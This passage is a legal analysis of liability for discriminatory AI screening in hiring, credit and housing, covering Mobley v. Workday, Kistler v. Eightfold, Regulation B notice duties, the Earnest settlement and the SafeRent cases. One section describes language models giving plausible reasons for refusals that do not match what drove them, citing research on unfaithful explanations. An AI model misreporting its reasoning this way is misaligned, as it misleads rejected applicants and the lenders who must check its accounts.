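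In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not expect agreement on it. Critics had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made the directive unnecessary, and the Commission was by then trying to cut digital regulation. The argument about product liability is weak for rejected applicants, because those rules mostly exclude their losses.

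The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters less for claims against employers, because equality law already shifts the burden of proof to them. It leaves applicants worse off in claims against vendors and model companies, where they must prove fault and causation under national law. German negligence law, for example, doesn't generally protect people against purely financial loss, and the directive wouldn't have changed that.

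### Claims in Cases A and B

In Case A, a 55-year-old whom the model rejected could realistically sue only the employer. Nobody reads the rejected applications, so Article 22 applies directly, without the SCHUFA ruling. The employer would have to show that automatic sifting was necessary and give her a human review if she asked for one. If the employer's own tests found a ratio of 0.60 between older and younger applicants, those results would be strong evidence for her equality claim. Meta made the base model but neither handled her data nor refused her a job, so she has no promising claim against it under these laws.

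In Case B, the rejected applicant's equality claim is still against the employer, even though the vendor chose the training records. She may also have a data protection claim against the vendor if it was a controller, and then either company might have to pay the full award. The employer must explain the decision but will need the vendor's help, so it should secure that help in the contract before it starts rejecting applicants.

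A rejected applicant may have to make a claim before she has any explanation. In *Bulicke* (2010), the Court of Justice accepted in principle a German rule that gave applicants two months from the rejection to make a discrimination claim. Under the GDPR, a company has one month to answer an access request, and can take two more if the request is complex.

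## Vendor liability for hiring discrimination in the United States

In Europe, a rejected applicant can usually claim compensation for discrimination only from the employer. In the United States, a federal judge in California has also let applicants sue a vendor of screening software, in *Mobley v. Workday*. No court has decided whether Workday discriminated. The judge's rulings treat the vendor as a kind of employer, so this section starts with the rules for employers.

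### The employer's own liability

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over at employers with at least 20 employees, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits disability discrimination.

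An applicant can allege disparate treatment, meaning the employer intended to discriminate, or disparate impact, meaning a neutral-looking practice did unjustified harm to a protected group. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has held that an employer's awareness of a policy's adverse effects doesn't prove intent. An employer that measured a ratio of 0.60 between older and younger applicants and kept using its model would be taking a serious risk, but the measurement alone wouldn't establish disparate treatment.

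An applicant claiming disparate impact must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The ADEA's defence is easier, because the employer only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. As under EU law, showing that a model accurately copies recruiters' decisions wouldn't prove that it is job-related. Evidence that the people it favours do the job better would be much stronger.

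An employer whose model disproportionately screens out Black applicants can't defend it by pointing to the diversity of the people it finally hires. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency's written test failed a disproportionate number of Black candidates for promotion, but the agency then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than White ones. The Supreme Court held that those who had failed the test could still sue.

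Employers also remain responsible when they use someone else's software. The Supreme Court said in 1978 that employers can't avoid their responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programmes to others. But an individual claim is often too small to attract a lawyer, because Title VII allows back pay and court orders for disparate impact but no punitive damages or compensation for distress. A single rejected applicant also has no statistics on how other applicants fared. A case against a vendor can bring together people who applied to many employers.

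### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that ran on Workday's platform, and that every employer rejected him. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

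Workday argued that Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act didn't cover it because it sold software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She read "agent" to include an outside company to which an employer delegates a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview.

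She didn't accept that Workday was an employment agency, a separate category in the statutes. An employment agency finds workers for employers, but Mobley found the jobs himself and came across Workday's software only when he applied. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because nothing in the complaint suggested that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate.

At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they plausibly describe a violation. Judge Lin compared Mobley's rejections to 100 qualified applicants like him all failing at one employer. That comparison was enough for the case to continue, but it would be weak proof at trial. If qualified applicants had a 3% chance of an interview each time they applied, about one in twenty would fail 100 times in a row by chance. The plaintiffs will need to compare how the tools treated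 older and younger applicants.

In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age claim, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The group, called a collective, consists of people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant qualifies if:

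- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application
- the result wasn't a recommendation to hire
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically

One of Workday's tools compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting and reports a match from "strong" down to "low". Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, but the judge thought a "low" score could count as a refusal to recommend an applicant. She left the parties to work out which scores would count.

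Preliminary certification only lets the court send notices to possible members of the collective. Workday can ask the judge to break up the collective once both sides have gathered their evidence. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform during the period, and that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that the size of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. According to Charap and Houri (2023, since updated), she approved a notice plan on 2 December 2025. *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the case had thousands of plaintiffs by April 2026.

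### The 2026 rulings

The age claim depends on whether the ADEA lets job applicants, as well as employees, sue for disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that the relevant provision, which protects a person's "status as an employee", doesn't cover applicants. On 6 March 2026, Judge Lin held that applicants can sue. Workday had argued that a 2017 decision in the same district, which also favoured applicants, couldn't survive *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Judge Lin found that the 2017 decision hadn't relied on deference (HR Dive, 2026). She also found the long-standing view of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, that applicants can sue persuasive in its own right.

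Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the March order changed little, since applicants had been bringing such claims for years. That may understate the risk to the plaintiffs. In July, Judge Lin declined to let Workday appeal immediately because an appeal wouldn't bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The Ninth Circuit may therefore not consider the question until after a final judgment. If it then agreed with the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, the collective would lose its disparate impact claim, though Mobley's race claim under Title VII would remain.

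The March order also dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint didn't explain how software could detect either condition. The plaintiffs then alleged that the tools could detect employment gaps, medical leave and patterns suggesting treatment and recovery. In June the judge let the claim proceed, accepting that a gap in a CV can be a proxy for illness. She did not find that Workday's tools use these details.

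In the most important part of the June ruling, the judge rejected Workday's argument that California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) couldn't help plaintiffs who live outside the state. She did so because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, trained and operated its tools at its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on *Raines*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an employer's agent directly liable for its own part in activities FEHA regulates. The plaintiffs therefore needn't first prove that a Workday customer broke the law.

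Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that customers keep full control of hiring, that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs may not see all the results of those tests. In May, another judge in the case refused to order Workday to hand over bias-testing data that its lawyers had curated, because attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*).

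### The case for treating a vendor as an agent

Judge Lin starts from the statutes' words "any agent" and asks what job the employer has handed over. Choosing whom to interview is a central part of hiring. An outside firm paid to read CVs and reject candidates would be doing the employer's work, and the statutes make no exception for a firm that does it with software. If they did, employers could pass hiring, firing and pay decisions to software companies that anti-discrimination law didn't reach.

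The same test excludes most software. If an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in the choice. According to the plaintiffs, Workday's tools differ because they recommend some candidates and reject others rather than simply applying rules the employer wrote.

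The judge supported this with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they haven't intentionally discriminated, and nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor counts as an agent. The example is a good reason to cover vendors that discriminate on purpose, but she had dismissed the claims that Workday did so. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, for which an employer is liable whether or not it knew what the tool was doing.

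In practice, each employer sees only its own applicants, and someone who applied once to each of 100 employers can't show a pattern at any of them. Only the vendor can compare results across all its customers, and it is also the one that can change the tool.

### Objections about precedent and control

Workday relies mainly on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors aren't personally liable as their employer's agents. Workday argues that the phrase "any agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Judge Lin replied that the court in *Miller* wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, and that an employer can easily discipline its own staff. Workday is a large company, and its customers don't control its tools as closely as an employer controls its staff.

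In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay for the *Stanford Law Review Online*, Chang (2026) argues that Congress left "agent" undefined and so adopted its common-law meaning, which requires both sides to agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under its control. This makes it harder to treat a vendor as the employer's agent, because the employer can't inspect or direct the vendor's scoring. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual decisions.

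Some of these powers are weak evidence of control. A company can cancel its cleaning contract, for example, without having any say over how the cleaners work. Settings that let an employer tell the tool what to look for are better evidence, but they also make the tool more like the spreadsheet. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that employers had enough control to make Workday their agent, but not so much that its software merely applied their criteria. The allegation that Workday's tools learn from data and form their own assessments helps show that the software did more than apply employers' criteria, but it makes it harder to show that employers had enough control.

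When a tool only recommends candidates, Chang would treat its vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, but not if they treat them as one input among several. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, where a credit score counted as a decision because banks nearly always followed it. Under Chang's test, a vendor could be the agent of one customer but not of another that bought the same product. If that test prevailed, Workday would have a stronger argument for breaking up the collective, because the collective's definition doesn't depend on how much weight each employer gave the scores.

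Vendors could also object that they can't defend a score as job-related when they know little about the job. That is a real problem for a company with thousands of customers, though less so for one that advertises how well it matches people to jobs. A broader objection is that liability would cripple the software industry, but Chang notes that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced agency liability for decades.

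He also cites as support the agreement among Judge Lin, California's regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers, whom he calls independent drafters. They aren't very independent, because the regulators finalised their definition of "agent" after her ruling and the lawyers were drafting a complaint for her to read. The theory fits the statutes' wording, but other judges are free to reject it until an appeals court considers it.

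### Whether the model company would be an agent too

The May 2025 order addresses a situation close to that of a customer that tunes its own model. Judge Lin wrote that Workday doesn't deny anyone a recommendation if it scores or screens applicants using only criteria the employer alone selected. In that case, its software would again be like the spreadsheet.

A tuned model differs somewhat from a spreadsheet, even when the employer supplied every training record, because nobody wrote down its criteria and the base model can add its own biases. But a supplier becomes an employer's agent by accepting a task from it, and an employer that tunes a general model has not asked the model company to choose its staff.

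| Arrangement | What shapes the choice of applicants | Is the supplier probably the employer's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer tunes weights it has downloaded | The employer's records and the base model | No; the model company has taken on no task for it |
| The employer tunes a model on the model company's service | The employer's records and the base model | Probably not, though the model company runs the model |
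| A vendor tunes a model and sells a tool that ranks or rejects applicants | The vendor's records and the base model | The vendor probably is; the model company probably isn't |
| The model company sells its own hiring tool | The model company's data and design | Probably |

Chang agrees that a company that publishes weights isn't an agent of an employer that runs them, because the employer delegates nothing to it by contract. A hosted service is a closer case, because the model company has a contract with the employer and its machines produce the word "reject". An applicant could argue, as Judge Lin reasoned about Workday, that agency depends on the function the software performs. The model company could answer that it agreed only to run a model for any lawful purpose, and that its usage policy requires a person to review hiring decisions. That answer would be less convincing if the company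 had helped the employer design the screening or advertised the service for rejecting candidates.

*Mobley* may clarify who is responsible for bias that a tool learned from a customer. The plaintiffs allege that one Workday tool detects which groups an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people from them. Workday says the tool only connects customers to other companies' tests. Judge Lin deferred the question of whether any disparity comes from employers' preferences or from Workday's algorithms. If Workday isn't responsible for preferences its tool learned from customers, a model company whose customer did the tuning would have an even stronger argument that it isn't responsible.

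California law also lets applicants sue those who aid and abet discrimination. The helper must know that the employer is breaking the law and give it substantial assistance. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's aiding and abetting claim in 2024 because he hadn't identified an employer that discriminated or explained how Workday knew. A model company that kept running a hiring model after seeing strong evidence of unlawful discrimination would be more exposed. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all headquartered in California, so the June 2026 ruling could also help applicants from other states. They would still have to show that the company took part in the discrimination or knowingly assisted it.

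### Kistler v. Eightfold

A second case does not depend on whether the vendor is the employer's agent. On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and another applicant sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job candidates for large employers. The suit began in a California state court and is now in the same federal district as *Mobley*.

The plaintiffs suing Eightfold rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 statute that regulates companies whose reports on people help others decide about credit, jobs and similar matters. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains their claim that Eightfold's "Match Score" is such a report. The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold gathered information from unverified outside sources without applicants' knowledge or consent. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) describes their allegation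 that Eightfold labels people "team player" or "introvert" before any recruiter reads their applications.

If the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies, an employer must warn an applicant before rejecting her because of a report, wait a reasonable time and then send a second notice. The company supplying the report must have the employer certify that it will follow these rules, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) describes. Applicants would learn about a score before they lost the job, which *Mobley* can't ensure.

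The plaintiffs don't have to prove that the score is biased. National Law Review puts the damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, without proof of loss. For 10,000 applicants with one violation each, that would be $1 million to $10 million. But a vendor could comply by sending the right notices and go on supplying a discriminatory score.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates share intentionally or customers provide. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It argued that it supplies software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* identifies another possible defence, an exemption for information that concerns only dealings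 between the applicant and the company making the report.

Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers a vendor may depend largely on where its information comes from. A vendor that adds outside data about an applicant resembles a credit agency, while one that only analyses the CV an applicant submits is more like an office software supplier. A fine-tuned model draws on other people's past outcomes but adds no new facts about the applicant. Its vendor might still be covered, because the Act applies to companies that evaluate information as well as those that collect it.

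### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC backed Mobley in a court brief in April 2024, but federal policy has since reversed. Chang lists the changes. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority, including under Title VII. In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the disparate impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal funding.

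The EEOC also wants to withdraw the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule of thumb and explain how employers can show that a test with an adverse impact is job-related. The law firm Ogletree reported that the agency planned to act in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule. The agency has also proposed to end the reports that larger employers must file on the race and sex of their workers. Seyfarth, another law firm, calls these reports the federal government's most comprehensive source of such information.

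Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an executive order can't remove it. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* notes that disparate impact claims remain available under federal and state law. Before suing, applicants must file a charge with the EEOC, normally within 180 or 300 days depending on the state, but they can go to court even if the agency does nothing. *Mobley* is a private lawsuit, and Judge Lin's 2026 rulings came after the executive order.

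Private plaintiffs have nonetheless lost the help of the EEOC, which can investigate an employer and demand its records before anyone sues. That power is valuable when the evidence is inside a model. Losing the 1978 guidelines could hurt employers too, because they would no longer have an official method for validating their tests.

A policy change would threaten the age claim more than the agency theory. Chang points out that Judge Lin based the agency theory on the statutes' wording and court decisions, so withdrawing guidance doesn't weaken it. But Lin gave some weight to the EEOC's long-standing view that the ADEA protects applicants from disparate impact. If the EEOC abandoned that view, Workday would have a better argument on appeal.

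### American claims in Cases A and B

In Case A, the employer faces the claim alone. If its tuned model rejected Black applicants disproportionately, they could sue for disparate impact under Title VII anywhere in the country, and the employer would have to prove that the model was job-related. A rejected 55-year-old's options depend on where she sues. In Atlanta, Eleventh Circuit precedent would bar a federal disparate impact claim, so she would have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate by age. In San Francisco, a judge could follow Judge Lin and let the claim proceed. She would not have a promising federal claim against Meta in either city if the employer had tuned Llama 3.3 70B on its own machines.

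In Case B, the employer is still liable for the results of the tool it bought, but applicants could also sue the vendor as the employer's agent. The vendor chose the training records from earlier clients' decisions, so it could hardly claim that its tool merely applied this employer's criteria. If the vendor designed and ran the tool in California, applicants from other states might also be able to use California law. A claim like Kistler's would be weaker unless the vendor had added outside information about the applicants.

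Either company might ask its lawyers to direct the matched test of older and younger applicants to try to keep the results private, as Workday did with its data. But it would then have difficulty using those results to prove that the model was fair.

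## Credit and housing decisions under US law

US lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. Rejected job applicants mostly have no such right. The lender must give this explanation even if another company built its model, and it can't refuse because the model is too complicated to explain. Tenants have a weaker right to an explanation, but they have sometimes been able to sue the company that scored them. In July 2023, two federal courts reached different results in cases against the same tenant-screening company, which had changed its name between the two cases.

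### The lender's duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements it, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, its adverse action notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. Saying only that she failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low isn't enough.

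These duties fall on creditors, which Regulation B defines as those who regularly take part in credit decisions. A vendor whose software issued the refusals might fit that definition, but a company that only published the model's weights would not. A borrower therefore has to go to the lender for an answer, even if the lender needs a supplier's help to give one.

The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons a lender gives must describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and must not omit any principal reason. CDIA, a trade association for credit reporting companies, quotes the commentary's rule that a lender must disclose the real reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

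The rule is easy to follow with a conventional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. For example, if she scored 20 for existing debts, 30 for payment history and 35 for time in her job, and the averages were 45, 40 and 38, her shortfalls would be 25, 10 and 3. The principal reasons would then be her debts, followed by her payment history. This comparison isn't possible with a language model, because it doesn't assign points to each factor.

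A lender that violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can owe an applicant her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at the lower of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth. Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors in notices, such as those due to a computer malfunction, if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. A language model that writes a plausible but false reason for a denial hasn't malfunctioned, and a lender that never checked the reasons would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable.

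### Why a model's own reasons may be wrong

A fine-tuned language model will give a reason for any refusal if the prompt asks for one. It writes the reason by producing words that are likely to follow the preceding text, and after the word "deny", a likely continuation is a reason lenders often give for denying loans. That reason may be correct, but nothing ensures that it is what led the model to write "deny". Asking for the reasons before the decision doesn't solve the problem, because a detail such as the applicant's address could influence both.

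In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, and the models then leaned towards A on new questions. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported these biased answers, only one mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do better, but a lender would have to test whether its own model does.

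The mortgage experiments by Agarwal and colleagues had a similar result. Insufficient cash appeared as a reason far more often when the finance-tuned model refused applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in Georgia than when it refused the same applications placed in White neighbourhoods. The prompts didn't include savings, so a lender that copied those reasons into its notices would have told applicants they were short of cash with no figure to support the claim.

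Fine-tuning a model on old notices doesn't necessarily make the reasons it gives for refusals more accurate. If the training records include the reasons staff gave for past refusals, the model learns to give the same kinds of reasons, whether or not they were accurate.

As with job applications, a lender can get better evidence by changing one detail at a time and measuring how much the probability of refusal falls. An invented result might look like this:

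| Application | Probability of refusal | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 80% | |
| Debts cut to the level of people who only just pass | 45% | 35 points |
| Address moved to a neighbourhood where most applicants pass | 55% | 25 points |
| Two more years in the current job | 76% | 4 points |

If the model had given high debts and a short time in the job as the reasons, the notice would have been wrong about the time in the job. The test suggests that the address mattered much more than that, so the lender would have to disclose it. That disclosure could also be evidence of racial discrimination, so the lender has a strong reason to run the test before using the model on real applicants.

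Changing one detail of an application at a time doesn't always reveal the reasons for a decision. Two details may matter only in combination, and a letter from the applicant doesn't divide neatly into factors. Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for finding the reasons, but the lender must be able to defend the one it chooses.

A simpler approach would be for the lender to have the language model extract facts from the documents, such as income and time in a job, and have a conventional scorecard make the decision. The reasons for a refusal would then come from the scorecard, and staff could check the extracted facts against the documents. The lender would lose any accuracy the tuned model gained from reading the whole application, but it could explain its refusals.

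### What the consumer bureau has changed

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on these problems. In the first, from 2022, the bureau said that lenders must give specific reasons even if a complex algorithm makes them hard to identify. In the second, released in 2023 and officially published in 2024 (CFPB, 2024), it said that lenders couldn't rely on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms if none of those reasons was accurate.

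The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It probably withdrew the second circular too, since the law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the bureau withdrew "multiple" items on AI and adverse action notices. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawals aren't necessarily final, but that it shouldn't enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

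Lenders still have the duties that the circulars interpreted, because those duties come from the Act and Regulation B. Borrowers can sue over a false notice, and states can act too. But federal enforcement has become less likely, and borrowers can no longer cite the circulars in court as the bureau's current view.

The bureau has also joined the wider federal retreat from disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 21 July 2026 removes every reference to disparate impact from Regulation B. The bureau will no longer use statistical disparities to find discrimination under ECOA, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, objects in *CFPB Guts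 Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule also weakens protection for people whom lenders discourage from applying.

Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and after *Loper Bright* judges don't have to defer to the bureau's reading. A borrower can still argue that ECOA covers disparate impact, but now has to argue against the regulation.

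Mortgage applicants have stronger protection because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act allows disparate impact claims, and an agency can't overrule that holding. Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Court declined to review a Second Circuit ruling that let such claims over mortgage lending go ahead. The denial leaves that ruling in force but doesn't endorse it.

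The Fair Housing Act doesn't prohibit age discrimination. If a tuned model refused mortgages to Black applicants and to older applicants at disproportionate rates, the Black applicants would have a well-established disparate impact claim, while the older applicants would have only a disputed one under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, along with any claims available under state law.

### The Earnest settlement

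States have continued to enforce the notice rules. On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts settled with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and terms. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

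According to the Attorney General, Earnest's staff had to choose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu when they refused an application. At various times the menu lacked factors that Earnest's models used, such as the average rate of loan defaults at the applicant's university. If the real reason wasn't listed, staff picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, and when it didn't produce a specific reason, an employee had to supply one without knowing why the application had failed. A lender that fine-tuned a language model on such records would train it to give these substitute reasons.

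The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest designed one lending model, at least in part, to replicate decisions on an earlier product. Until 2018, underwriters on that product could overrule the model's recommendations with no written policy on exceptions. They could, for example, offer better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm. Internal messages discussed individual underwriters' biases. Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. Of the enforcement cases here, this one comes closest to the problem of tuning a model on past decisions, although nothing suggests that Earnest used a language model.

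Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to:

- test its models for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update
- keep an inventory of each model's training data and parameters
- keep records of every algorithmic lending decision for four years
- have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models
- be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every individual notice

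The settlement doesn't define "interpretable", but a tuned model with 70 billion parameters would hardly be interpretable in the ordinary sense. The inventory would also be difficult to compile. A lender can list its own training examples but usually not the model company's, and if it tunes a closed model, it never receives the parameters.

These terms bind only Earnest, though they show other lenders what the state considers reasonable. The Attorney General relied on the state's consumer protection law and treated breaches of the federal notice rules as unfair practices under that law, so withdrawing a federal circular doesn't remove her power to act. The new Regulation B weakens her argument that using the university default rate violated ECOA, but she also alleged that using it was itself an unfair practice.

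### Bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

From 2011, federal supervisors also expected banks to validate any model they relied on, including lending models, by testing whether it was sound and worked as intended. On 17 April 2026, the three main banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, summarises the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets it out in full.

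The new guidance still covers statistical models that turn data into quantitative estimates, including those that banks buy from vendors. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

The guidance covers a bank's conventional scorecard, but because of the exclusion it may not cover a tuned language model that replaces the scorecard, even though the language model is harder to explain. A bank could argue that a tuned model that only returns a probability of default is a statistical model and therefore covered, and a careful bank would treat it as one. The OCC's bulletin doesn't discuss this case.

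The exclusion matters less than it seems, because the guidance isn't binding even on the models it covers. The OCC says that failing to follow it won't lead to supervisory criticism. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that criticism is still possible when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. Inaccurate adverse action notices would be such a violation. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI remains subject to the general expectations on risk management. The Risk.net article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were already validating generative models by default before the agencies withdrew the old guidance.

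As of June, the agencies still planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), but this request would create no new rules. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) notes that the OCC expects that banks may extend generative AI to "material financial decisions". The OCC lists lack of explainability among the risks. Banks may therefore be lending with these models before their supervisors have said how to validate them. This guidance doesn't cover lenders that aren't banks.

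### Louis v. SafeRent

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who uses a credit or screening report to refuse a tenant must name the company that supplied it and tell the tenant that she can get a copy and dispute errors. The landlord doesn't have to give specific reasons, as a lender must, so the tenant may learn only that a score was too low.

That happened to Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts whose publicly funded housing voucher covered about 69% of her rent. In 2021 the property manager Metropolitan refused her an apartment because of her SafeRent Score, a number between 200 and 800 that uses credit history, bankruptcies and evictions to predict how a tenant will perform. She offered references, but Metropolitan replied that it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the result. She rented elsewhere for $200 more a month.

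Louis and another voucher holder sued. They alleged that the score disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants because it gave too much weight to debts unrelated to rent and none to housing vouchers. Landlords chose the minimum score, but they couldn't see how SafeRent calculated scores or change the formula.

SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act didn't apply to it because it made no housing decisions. Judge Angel Kelley of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts disagreed in her *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023). The Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and she read this as concerning the result, regardless of who causes it. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision because it alone determined the scores. She also let claims under Massachusetts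 housing discrimination law proceed, since that law covers anyone who aids and abets a violation.

The parties settled before trial. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent pays up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. After administrative costs and awards to the two named plaintiffs, the rest goes to voucher holders in Massachusetts whom landlords refused because of their scores. The court approved the settlement on 20 November 2024. SafeRent admitted no fault and told Fortune (2024) that it still believes its scores comply with the law.

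SafeRent must also change its product for five years. It can't include a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation in reports from its "affordable" model. With its other models, landlords must certify that an applicant has no voucher before they can see a score. SafeRent can resume scoring voucher holders if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, finds the score valid for them.

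The wording of these changes doesn't limit them to Massachusetts, but SafeRent may still pass on other companies' ordinary credit scores. A landlord can therefore refuse a voucher holder because of a low credit score, which was much of what Louis objected to.

### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

SafeRent was sued under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, over a different product, CrimSAFE, which searches criminal records and tells landlords whether an applicant has a record of the kind they want to exclude. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked the property manager WinnResidential to let her son Mikhail, who had suffered a severe brain injury, move in with her. WinnResidential refused after CrimSAFE reported a record, which was a pending shoplifting charge that prosecutors later dropped. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut in *Connecticut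 Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), the leasing staff didn't tell Arroyo the reason and sent her to the screening company to find out.

The Connecticut court held a ten-day trial and ruled for CoreLogic on the housing discrimination claims, six days before Judge Kelley let the claims against SafeRent proceed. The court stressed that landlords set the criteria and decided whom to accept. Judge Kelley noted that the Connecticut court had ruled after hearing evidence and that its case involved a different product.

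The appeal came out the same way, but for a somewhat different reason. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that any type of defendant can be liable under the Fair Housing Act, including banks, insurers, estate agents and screening companies. But the plaintiff must show that the company directly caused the refusal, with no step between its conduct and the harm. Showing that the company could foresee the harm isn't enough.

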